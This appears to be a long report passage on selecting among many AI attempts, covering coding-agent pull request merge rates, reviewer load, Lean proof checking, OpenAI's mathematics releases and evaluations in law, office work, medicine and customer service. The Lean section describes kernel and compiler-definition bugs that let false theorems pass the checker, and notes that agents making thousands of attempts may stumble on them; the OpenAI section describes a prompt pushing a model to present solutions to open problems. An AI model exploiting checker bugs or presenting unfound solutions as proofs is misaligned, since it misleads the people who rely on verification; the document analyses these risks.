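Based on these results, a system that picks at random among passing patches would choose one fit to merge at most about half the time. That limit could be lower in deployment, where an agent has no hidden tests written for the particular bug.

### What merge rates measure

GitHub projects accept coding agents' pull requests more often than METR's results would suggest. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

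The people who assigned the work in these pull requests could choose easy jobs instead of a fixed set of bugs. They could also repair the result, and they often decided whether to accept it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 by who had handled them. In 78.9% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer read the code, made any necessary fixes and merged it, so these merges partly reflect the developer's own work.

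Acceptance rates also vary by type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found rates of 84.0% for routine chores, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Agents may be better at chores, or reviewers may be less strict about them. Copilot's acceptance rate was 68.0% in that study and 43.0% in the other study, so an agent's merge rate depends heavily on which pull requests the researchers count.

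Acceptance also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that the odds of a project accepting an agent's performance fix rose by a factor of 1.30 for every ten-point increase in the share of earlier agent pull requests it had merged. In projects that accepted nearly everything, a high merge rate is mostly evidence of the project's habits. Those projects merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of the merged fixes had no third-party review.

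*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for human pull requests. More review should make acceptance more informative. Raida and Hou found nearly the same merge rate with one person involved (81.2%) as with several (80.3%), but the two groups handled different work, mostly features in one and fixes in the other, so the similar rates don't show that extra reviewers add nothing.

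### The load on reviewers

Leaving the choice to users also takes time, and company data suggest that reviewers have little to spare. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after introducing coding agents, with no significant increase in software releases. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often, and the time from submission to merge rose by 49%. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the averages as 7.03 days before and 10.48 days after.

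The share of the companies' employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, but the number of pull requests rose by 23%, leaving each reviewer with roughly 8% more. Each pull request also received 35% more comments. Agents opened 10.8% of the pull requests. Asking an agent for four attempts takes little effort, but if each of those pull requests had arrived as four alternatives, reviewers would have had about a third more changes to read.

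LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. Even the best-performing organisations merged only 79% of agents' changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. One explanation is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to push it through.

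Yet in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than human ones in every month. Both results can be right. Time to merge covers only merged pull requests, so the median excludes any that wait for weeks and are then closed. The datasets also cover different projects, one from public repositories and the other from companies.

### What happens after the merge

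If reviewers accept wrong patches, some of those patches should later be reverted (undone) or need further fixes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the odds of a revert for five agents' pull requests ranged from half to 1.31 times the odds for human ones. Per line of code, agents' changes needed no more follow-up work than people's. The study could not determine whether agents write cautious code or people give them simple, well-specified tasks.

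*Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a less favourable result: 3.68% of agent pull requests were followed by a fix within 30 days, a higher share than for human ones. It is hard to infer an error rate from such a figure. A 4% fix rate could result from 20% of accepted patches being wrong and people fixing a fifth of those within a month, or from only 4% being wrong and people fixing them all in that time.

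Researchers have also measured how long merged lines last before someone changes them, with conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested whether differences in method explained the conflict. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 versions of the analysis, each with a different combination of defensible choices.

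Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code in the same projects. The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner. But lines in one project often change together, and when they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed that difference, no more than with shuffled labels. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

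Even a reliable measure of survival wouldn't measure correctness. If the warehouse merged attempt 3, its code would stay in place until somebody complained about an empty box. A wrong line could last for years in a part of the program that nobody uses.

### Learning from what users choose

A coding product can record when a user applies, edits or later reverts a patch. A developer could use these records to train the agent, by rewarding patches that resemble the ones people kept, or to train a scorer. If a user picks one of four patches, that choice gives three pairs in which the chosen patch beat another. A scorer trained on many such pairs could rank the agent's attempts for the next user. OpenAI already pursued this kind of approval when it trained codex-1 to match human style and preferences in pull requests.

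The records are biased towards errors that users don't notice in time. Suppose 100 users each choose between attempts 2 and 3 after testing only an order of 25 items, which both patches handle correctly. If attempt 3 looks simpler, perhaps 60 choose it. Within a month, ten of those users notice an empty box and revert. The log then contains 50 lasting acceptances of attempt 3, the wrong patch, and 40 of attempt 2, the right one. A scorer trained on that log would rank attempt 3 first for the next 100 users, so more of them would choose it.

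*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* reports that the median time to a decision on a Codex pull request was under an hour, which is far too short for rare errors to appear. Waiting for reverts helps, but it delays the signal, and ten reverts were not enough to correct the log in the example.

A user's choice also depends on which attempts they see. A user who sees only attempts 1, 3 and 4 might reasonably pick attempt 3, because it at least sends all the items, and the log would then record a wrong patch as the winner. A product can reduce this problem by letting users reject every attempt and by recording their edits. If the manager changes "add one" to "round up" before merging, the edit shows the fault much more precisely than a rejection would.

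Rejections alone are hard to learn from. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers abandoned many of the rejected agent pull requests, while others were duplicates or failed their builds or tests. In another study it cites, most rejected pull requests had no comments on any line of code. A scorer that treats every rejected pull request as bad code would penalize some that reviewers were just too busy to finish reviewing.

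The largest omission from the records is how the unchosen attempts would have performed. A log can show that users kept the second of four patches, but the other three never ran in the real project. They might all have been correct, or one of them might have been the only patch without a hidden fault. A high acceptance rate or a low revert rate therefore cannot be used to measure the verification gap.

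A company can recover some of this information if it saves the unused patches. When the complaint about the empty box arrives, the warehouse can turn it into a test and run both that test and the original one on all five attempts. Attempts 2 and 5 pass, which shows that a working patch was available when the manager approved attempt 3. This method covers only errors that somebody reports. For the rest, the company would have to pay someone to examine a random sample of accepted patches and their unused alternatives more carefully than the first reviewer did.

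## Cases from mathematics and verified software, where a proof checker decides

In mathematics, a system can sometimes tell at once whether an attempt is correct by using a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a valid proof, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt (coverage) is therefore almost equal to the share for which the system selects a correct attempt (selection accuracy).

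### How a proof checker accepts a proof

The mathematical results below rely on Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models write claims and proofs as code. The warehouse could use Lean to state that, for every order of n items, its program should provide enough boxes to hold all the items and leave fewer than ten spaces empty. For b boxes, this means n ≤ 10b < n + 10.

We can prove this for attempt 2, which rounds up, by dividing n by ten to get a quotient q and a remainder r. If r is zero, the program gives q boxes, which hold exactly n items. Otherwise it gives q + 1 boxes, which leaves 10 − r empty spaces, a number from 1 to 9. These two cases cover every possible order, while an ordinary test covers only one order.

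Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* (2026) describes how Lean checks such a proof in two stages. A large program called the elaborator first expands the author's shorthand into a complete derivation in a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step of the derivation follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If the elaborator builds a faulty derivation, the kernel rejects it. The check is the same whether an agent found the proof by a lucky guess or a mathematician worked on it for a year.

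Attempt 3 leaves ten spaces empty for an order of 20 items, so the claim is false for that program and has no valid proof. As long as Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel has no bugs, the false positive rate is zero.

The drawback is that a person or a model has to write the whole proof in Lean before Lean can check it. Translating a correct argument from ordinary mathematical prose can take longer than the original work.

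### Bugs in the checker

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to a post-mortem quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a false statement, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* in the Lean Language Reference (2026), warn that the bug would have allowed a proof of any theorem.

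*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a different way to prove a false theorem in Lean, using a flaw outside the kernel. The logical definition of one text-handling function disagreed with its compiled code. For a tiny slice taken from an enormously distant position in a text, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million. Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks next to the fake proof, but a list of the proof's axioms included an extra one, which assumes that the compiler is correct.

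Users can therefore choose how strictly to check. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes these levels:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's proof, though earlier results it uses may be unfinished |
| List of axioms | No unfinished steps, added assumptions or reliance on compiled code anywhere in the proof |
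| Replay with lean4checker | No theorem entered the records without passing the kernel |
| The comparator tool | The theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement, and every kernel in use accepts the proof |

The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends the last check for both. An agent that makes thousands of attempts might come across a bug by accident. If only one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem, even a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would mean that at most about half of the accepted attempts are correct.

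Checking a proof with several kernels helps because different programmers wrote them in different languages and are unlikely to have made the same mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026). The nanoda kernel did not have the July bug, but it had a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs, so even agreement between two kernels did not guarantee that a proof was correct.

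### What a person still judges

A proof checker can't establish whether the formal statement matches what somebody wanted. If the warehouse's statement had required only that all items fit in the boxes, attempt 3 would have a valid proof, even though the customer would get an empty box. The false positive rate, measured against the formal statement, would still be zero.

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions for any proof presented as verified in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug? Software can check the second and third and help with the fourth, but a person who understands the subject has to answer the first.

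That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude that month. The formal proof has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the statement is one line. It was already in Lean's shared mathematical library, so nobody wrote it for this proof. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled the proof, that comparator confirmed it proved this statement, and that every kernel accepted it.

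OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles, was harder to judge. The company announced in October that a model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, and described this as part of another Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) objects to the kind of existence proved. The official problem description excludes this weak kind unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as a minimum mass for the theory's particles. More Lean checking can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the problem requires.

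Somebody also has to decide whether a theorem was worth proving. Any system can produce endless true but uninteresting statements, such as the sums of pairs of large numbers. *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* (Marcus, 2026) discusses a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao warned of "proof indigestion", an excess of AI-made results that are true but not necessarily useful.

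### Ten thousand agents on one problem

One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem includes this version, so the result settles the problem.

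OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how researchers divided agents into groups that worked on different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The researchers also assigned easier problems. About 100 agents solved one in roughly 50 hours, showing that the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force.

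The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. After the groups had explored different approaches, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents given such prompts found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

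Before the final check, a model therefore judged which insights were useful and the researchers judged which problem was promising, and either judgment could have wrongly filtered out a good idea. OpenAI describes the Lean work as a separate step after the agents had reached their solution. The kernel confirmed the result, but OpenAI does not describe it as helping to choose among the earlier ideas. If Codex had left out the insight that mattered, the final check could not have recovered it.

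These were also not 10,000 independent attempts, because agents within a group exchanged messages (2.7 million of them on Navier–Stokes) and the groups shared insights through Codex. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N doesn't apply when agents build on one another's work. This case is closer to the teams of agents that Wang and colleagues studied, but the final check is much more reliable.

Outsiders could confirm the theorem quickly. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that people had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, 2026). Reading the 166-page paper took longer, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that any person had completely verified it yet (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Science News, 2026).

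Someone has to read the paper separately because the formal proof is not a line-by-line translation of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the formal proof and found steps that differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate is stated and proved differently in Lean.

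An example in the same paper shows how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the argument given for this wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A reader who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

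Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only needs to know whether fluids can break down in this way can rely on the formal proof, but anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma.

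### One attempt at each of four thousand problems

For its release of October 6, 2026, OpenAI spread its computing power in the opposite way. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 of them. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

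There was usually only one attempt per problem, so the choice was which answers to publish and which to withhold. The prompt made this harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), quotes an instruction telling the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. A model that follows such an instruction may produce something that looks like a solution even when it has not found one.

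Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. For the rest, somebody had to read the argument to find out whether it was correct.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Mowshowitz notes that the three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. A kernel rejects a proof with this kind of error because the next step no longer follows.

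Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit and also revised 14 other papers, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. The three withdrawals are under 1% of the 722 papers, but they count only serious errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

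Experts have to check the other papers, and they may have to work out the argument themselves. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the release, called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. Without a formal proof or an expert's review, a reader can't tell whether that judgement is correct.

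Human review can also end without a firm answer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. After four years, a panel of 12 referees was only "99% sure" that the proof was right. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check it by computer. Doing the same for Navier–Stokes took seventeen hours, which suggests that computer checking has become much faster. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first.

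### Proofs about software

The method also works for programs, because a theorem can describe a program's behaviour, as with the boxes. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

An agent can attempt a machine-checked proof as many times as it needs to, because the checker will reject any faulty attempt. The value of the finished proof depends on the property it proves.

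Suppose an agent proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still have bugs, because the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program computes the right results. An agent could prove this about the warehouse's original program, which never crashes but leaves five items behind.

Proofs can cover more than crashes. *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming* (De Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. But "correct" here means only that the code meets a written specification. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of tests on Lean-verified software in which a fuzzer and Claude found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule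 out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs relied on but did not cover. The tests found no out-of-bounds reads in the Lean-generated code.

A company choosing among patches can use a proof of memory safety as a strong filter. Requiring the proof would remove every patch that can crash from a memory error, but the remaining patches might still do the wrong thing. To choose the right patch with a checker alone, someone would have to write down everything that counts as right, including the rule about fragile items that the warehouse's manager never mentioned.

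### The attempts that failed

Companies publish cases like these because they succeeded. OpenAI's September effort began with every open Millennium problem and a few others, then shifted to the one that looked most promising. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many proofs failed or report a second run on the same problem, so nobody can estimate the chance that another 10,000 agents would succeed.

It is also uncertain how much of the success came from the number of agents. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related problems, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

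Marcus had complained that an earlier OpenAI release offered "a numerator without a denominator". The October release gives a denominator. If each of the 372 results corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems, the model made publishable progress on about 9%. But that figure combines full and partial solutions, and it depends on how OpenAI picked the problems. Some were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had proposed them itself. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let other researchers see what kinds of problem the method suits.

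De Moura's account of zlib likewise describes one success. None of these cases compares a proof checker with another way of choosing among the same attempts, so they can't show how much the checker improved accuracy. They do show that it can be worth making a very large number of attempts when a check is this reliable.

### When the check is an experiment

Most scientific claims have no proof checker. A model can propose that a compound slows tumour growth, but someone has to grow cells and measure them to find out, and running more copies of the model doesn't speed up that experiment.

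Suppose a laboratory can run two experiments a month. A list of fifty candidate hypotheses is more likely to include a good one than a list of five, but the laboratory can still test only two. The extra candidates help only if someone can tell beforehand which two are most likely to be right.

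## Evaluations in law, medicine, office work and customer service, where no checker exists

A law firm with fifty drafts of a memo has much the same problem as the laboratory with fifty hypotheses. The best draft is probably better than a single draft would have been, but no program can check a memo as Lean checks a proof, so a lawyer has to read each draft closely to judge it. Quality is also a matter of degree, since a memo can state the right rule and still miss an exception. Headroom here therefore means the gap in quality between an average attempt and the best one in the pool.

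### A growing pool and a weak scorer

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports research for Thomson Reuters, a legal and tax information company that built a model, also called Thomson, by further training the open model Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers compared ways of spending more computing power on each answer to open-ended tasks in several fields. The best candidate answer improved steadily as the pool of candidates grew. But reward models' scores correlated only weakly with true quality, and choosing by those scores captured about 15% of the gain possible from always choosing the best candidate. A companion paper, *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild*, gives the details.

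*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found similar growth in the best candidate when models wrote titles for academic papers and product reviews in a particular user's style. An oracle compared up to 30 candidates with the user's actual text. The quality of the best one followed μ + σc√(ln N), where μ is the average quality, σ is the spread, c is a constant and N is the number of candidates. The gain over the average therefore grows slowly. Going from 5 candidates to 30 increases it by 45%, and doubling it requires going from 5 to 625.

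In a simple model, a weak scorer captures only part of this growth. Suppose that quality and score both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation r. A candidate's quality is then r times its score plus an error unrelated to the score. Picking the top score doesn't favour good or bad errors, so the expected quality of the pick is r times the expected top score. The top score has the same distribution as the top quality, so the scorer recovers a share r of the headroom, whatever the number of candidates.

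If drafts average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten averages 77.7. If a scorer's ratings correlate with those points at r = 0.15, the draft it rates highest averages 71.2. With a hundred drafts, the best averages 82.5 and the scorer's top-rated draft averages 71.9.

A larger pool helps only if the candidates differ. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) grouped small models' answers to 120 open-ended prompts by meaning, and for the typical prompt almost all the answers fell into one group. Voting by meaning did no better than submitting the answer most similar to the others. The paper concludes that the samples limit the result and that a better way of choosing would not help. However, both rules favour typical answers, so they would make similar choices even if one unusual answer were much better. A more direct test is to compare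 their choices with the highest-rated answer in each pool, and Chen, Parker and colleagues found with that kind of test that better selection could improve results.

### What a legal judge model needs

Scoring legal work is much easier with an expert's answer for comparison. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe a judge model that divides the expert's answer into required and merely helpful information. It then calculates how much of the required information a new answer covers, and how many of the new answer's claims the expert's answer supports. On questions from several US jurisdictions, these scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary judge model that gave one overall score.

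A judge does better when it has an expert's answer to compare against, but a firm that already had that answer wouldn't need the agent's. Such a judge is useful for comparing models on old questions or for training a scorer, but it can't choose among drafts on a new question.

Some parts of a legal answer can still be checked without an answer key. While training Thomson, the researchers used programs and judge models to check whether each cited case exists in a database, whether the written citation and its link lead to the same document, and whether that document supports the claim. A firm could apply the same checks to a pool of drafts and discard any that cite an invented case. A draft can pass all three checks and still be wrong, for instance if it relies on a case that a later court overruled or leaves out the case that decides the matter.

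Lawyers may also prefer one answer over another for reasons other than correctness. Chen, Parker and colleagues had 35 attorney editors write their own questions and compare anonymous answers from Thomson and rival systems. On legal questions, the editors preferred Thomson's answer in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 26% to 33%. Yet the editors rated the answers nearly equal on legal soundness. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Thomson scored 1.2 points lower on soundness, 6.5 higher on completeness and 5.7 higher on usefulness.

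The company's system, Thomson, had the advantage of being the only one with specialist legal tools, but it lacked its rivals' general web search. The comparison matters for selection because it shows that experts can clearly prefer one of two answers they consider about equally sound. A scorer trained on such preferences would learn mostly about completeness.

### Writing one answer from three

Fusion worked best in the Thomson experiments, recovering about 40% of the headroom. The model writes three answers, then reads them in a fourth call and writes a new one. If one draft cites the right statute and another gives the filing deadline, the fused memo can include both, whereas a selector can return only one of the drafts.

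The researchers had to adapt the method to a model that reasons before it answers. The markers around the earlier candidates' reasoning often confused the model in the fourth call, so the researchers replaced the markers with plain labels. The model also tended to copy the candidates' layout, so they told it to follow only the format the task required.

| Benchmark | One answer | Fusion | Gain in points |
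|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Eval v3 | 44.0% | 52.8% | 8.8 |
| Legal Research Bench | 73.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 |
| FAB v2 (finance) | 39.0% | 42.1% | 3.1 |
| Contract Scrub (final review of contracts) | 56.3% | 58.7% | 2.4 |
| Three academic legal tests, average | 68.4% | 70.7% | 2.3 |
| Everyday questions written by experts | 89.2% | 91.1% | 1.9 |

The three largest gains come from benchmarks that an outside company, Vals AI, evaluated. Chen, Parker and colleagues used fusion only on these benchmarks and two general ones, so the average gain might differ on other work.

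More candidates brought little further benefit. The researchers tried different pool sizes on five groups of benchmarks, and in four of those groups, doubling the budget from four calls to eight left results no better or made them worse. The best candidate would normally have been better in the larger pool, so the model must have failed to use it.

Fusion also helped the weaker model more. On four groups of benchmarks, it raised the original Qwen model's average score by 6.1 points to 71.2, and Thomson's by 2.0 points. But Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, at about a quarter of the cost of fusion. An organisation that answers many similar questions might therefore do better to train its model once than to pay for four calls for each question.

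The final call also requires judgement. If two of the three drafts cite a repealed tax rule, the model has to identify the third as correct. Parts that are sound separately can also be dangerous together. For example, one treatment plan might give a patient ibuprofen for pain, while another starts a blood thinner and uses paracetamol for the pain. Combining the ibuprofen with the blood thinner would raise the risk of serious bleeding.

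### Office questions that end in a number

Some professional tasks end in a single figure, so an agent's attempts can be put to a vote. Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) of the software company Databricks built *OfficeQA Pro* from 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins spanning nearly a century. Each of its 133 questions requires an agent to find the right tables and calculate an answer. The researchers ran agents based on three frontier models four times on every question, then compared the average run with a majority vote and with an oracle's choice.

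In this test, a single run was right on 53.4% of questions with Claude Opus 4.6, 51.9% with GPT-5.4 and 45.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both the vote and the oracle beat the average run, and the less accurate agents gained more from voting. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues attribute this to the stronger agents' consistency. If an agent gives the same answer four times, voting cannot change that answer, even if it is wrong. About half of the strongest agent's answers were wrong.

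Some consistent mistakes arise because the Treasury often revised a figure months or years after first publishing it. The agents' instructions were to use the latest version, but an agent that stops at the first matching table may do so on every run, and the outdated figure then wins the vote. Requiring every run to search later bulletins for a revision would catch this error without an answer key.

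Asking a person would not have reliably produced the right answer. Three people who had helped write the benchmark attempted 30 questions that they had neither written nor reviewed. The questions came from a version of the benchmark that included easier ones. With the same scanned documents, the three people were right 34.6% of the time and took 31 minutes per question, compared with 50.0% and 15 minutes for the agents. When given the exact pages, they were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the agents. They often took a figure from a table with a similar title, gave the answer in the wrong units or made a typing error.

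Choosing between two finished answers could be easier, because a reviewer can compare the two tables that the runs used and decide which one matches the question. This would replace half an hour of searching with a comparison of two pages, but it works only when the runs disagree.

The price also limits how often a company would want four runs. One run on a question cost about $8.10 with the Opus agent and $1.77 with the Gemini agent, before any discount for reusing earlier text. Four Opus runs would cost more than $32, which may be reasonable for a figure in a financial report but too much for a routine query.

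### Diagnoses and the cost of a rare mistake

A diagnosis can also be put to a vote if the agent picks from a fixed list of diseases. But the most likely diagnosis may be the wrong one to act on, because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

Suppose an agent diagnoses a patient with chest pain 20 times, answering heartburn 15 times and heart attack five times. A majority vote returns heartburn and discards the five heart attack answers. If the true chance of a heart attack were anywhere near 25%, a doctor would order a blood test at once. When missing a heart attack does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the test is worthwhile at any chance above 1%.

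Even a unanimous vote for heartburn couldn't show that the chance of a heart attack is that low. An agent that suggests a heart attack on 10% of its attempts and heartburn on the rest would still answer heartburn 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The share of attempts that name a disease also isn't the patient's chance of having it. To convert one into the other, a hospital needs records of earlier patients whose diagnoses it eventually confirmed, and the conversion might not hold for a different model or group of patients.

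The attempts can be more useful as a list of possible diagnoses. A doctor could rule out the dangerous ones first by ordering the test that best separates them from the rest. In differential testing, testers use a set of programs in much the same way, using disagreements between the programs to decide which inputs to examine.

Medical agents also have to carry out what someone decides. On MedAgentBench, even the attempts that a judge model selected were often wrong. Some medical errors, such as a wrong dose that a patient has already swallowed, can't be corrected later the way a wrong note can.

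### One attempt for each customer

Each customer sees only one of a customer-service agent's attempts. If the agent handles a type of request correctly three times in four, a quarter of the customers who make that request get a wrong result.

The benchmark family that began with tau-bench in 2024 uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n recorded attempts are correct, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With six correct attempts out of eight, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Coverage with four attempts (pass@4), the chance that at least one succeeds, is 100%, because only two of the eight attempts failed and any four must include a success.

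Agents with the same high average can differ widely in reliability. Chen, Parker and colleagues report that Thomson succeeded on 98.3% of the 114 telecom tasks in tau2-bench, tau-bench's successor, so it failed two. If the agent always fails those two tasks and always solves the others, pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts, is also 98.3%. If it instead has a 1.7% chance of failing each task on every attempt, pass^8 is 87%.

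Over a thousand requests spread evenly across the tasks, the company should expect about 17 errors either way. In the first case, it can find the two kinds of request that fail and send them to a person. In the second, errors could occur on any kind of request, and choosing among several attempts might prevent some of them. Getting several attempts is hard, though, because the company can't hold the same conversation with a customer five times and keep the best one.

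### Attempts need a copy of the world

Parallel attempts are easy to make for a patch or a memo, since the ones not chosen can go unused. An agent that issues refunds or books flights needs a separate copy of the company's system for each complete attempt, and something to stand in for the customer. Tau2-bench provides both, with a database for each run and a language model playing the customer. A simulated customer may not answer as the real one would, so the attempt that went best in simulation could still fail in practice.

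When an action can't be undone, such as making a payment, issuing a prescription or sending a message, the choice among proposed actions has to come before any of them is taken, as in the experiments with web agents.

Suppose the warehouse customer who was five items short writes to complain. The order cost $250, or $10 an item, and $200 worth has arrived. Four runs of a customer-service agent propose different remedies:

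| Proposal | Goods received plus refund | Matches the $250 paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the five missing items | $250 | Yes |
| Refund $50 | $250 | Yes |
| Refund the whole order | $450 | No |
| Send the items and refund $50 | $300 | No |

A one-line rule in the code can reject the last two before any money moves. The rule can't choose between the first two, but the customer can if asked in a single message. The runs share one conversation up to that point, so none needs its own copy of the customer.

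### How small errors add up

Choosing one action at a time is difficult because long tasks require very high accuracy at each step. If an agent picks correctly at 98% of steps, and any wrong step ruins the task, it has a 55% chance (0.98^30) of completing a 30-step task. To reach 95%, it would have to pick correctly at 99.83% of steps.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only 21% of 30-step tasks. If better choices at each step raised that rate to 98%, it would complete 55%, almost as many as a perfect choice among four complete runs of the weaker agent (62%). Choosing at each step also doesn't require a copy of the environment. But a poor method of choosing would affect all 30 steps too. In an earlier experiment on live websites, an agent was less successful when it voted among twenty proposals at each step than when it took the first proposal.

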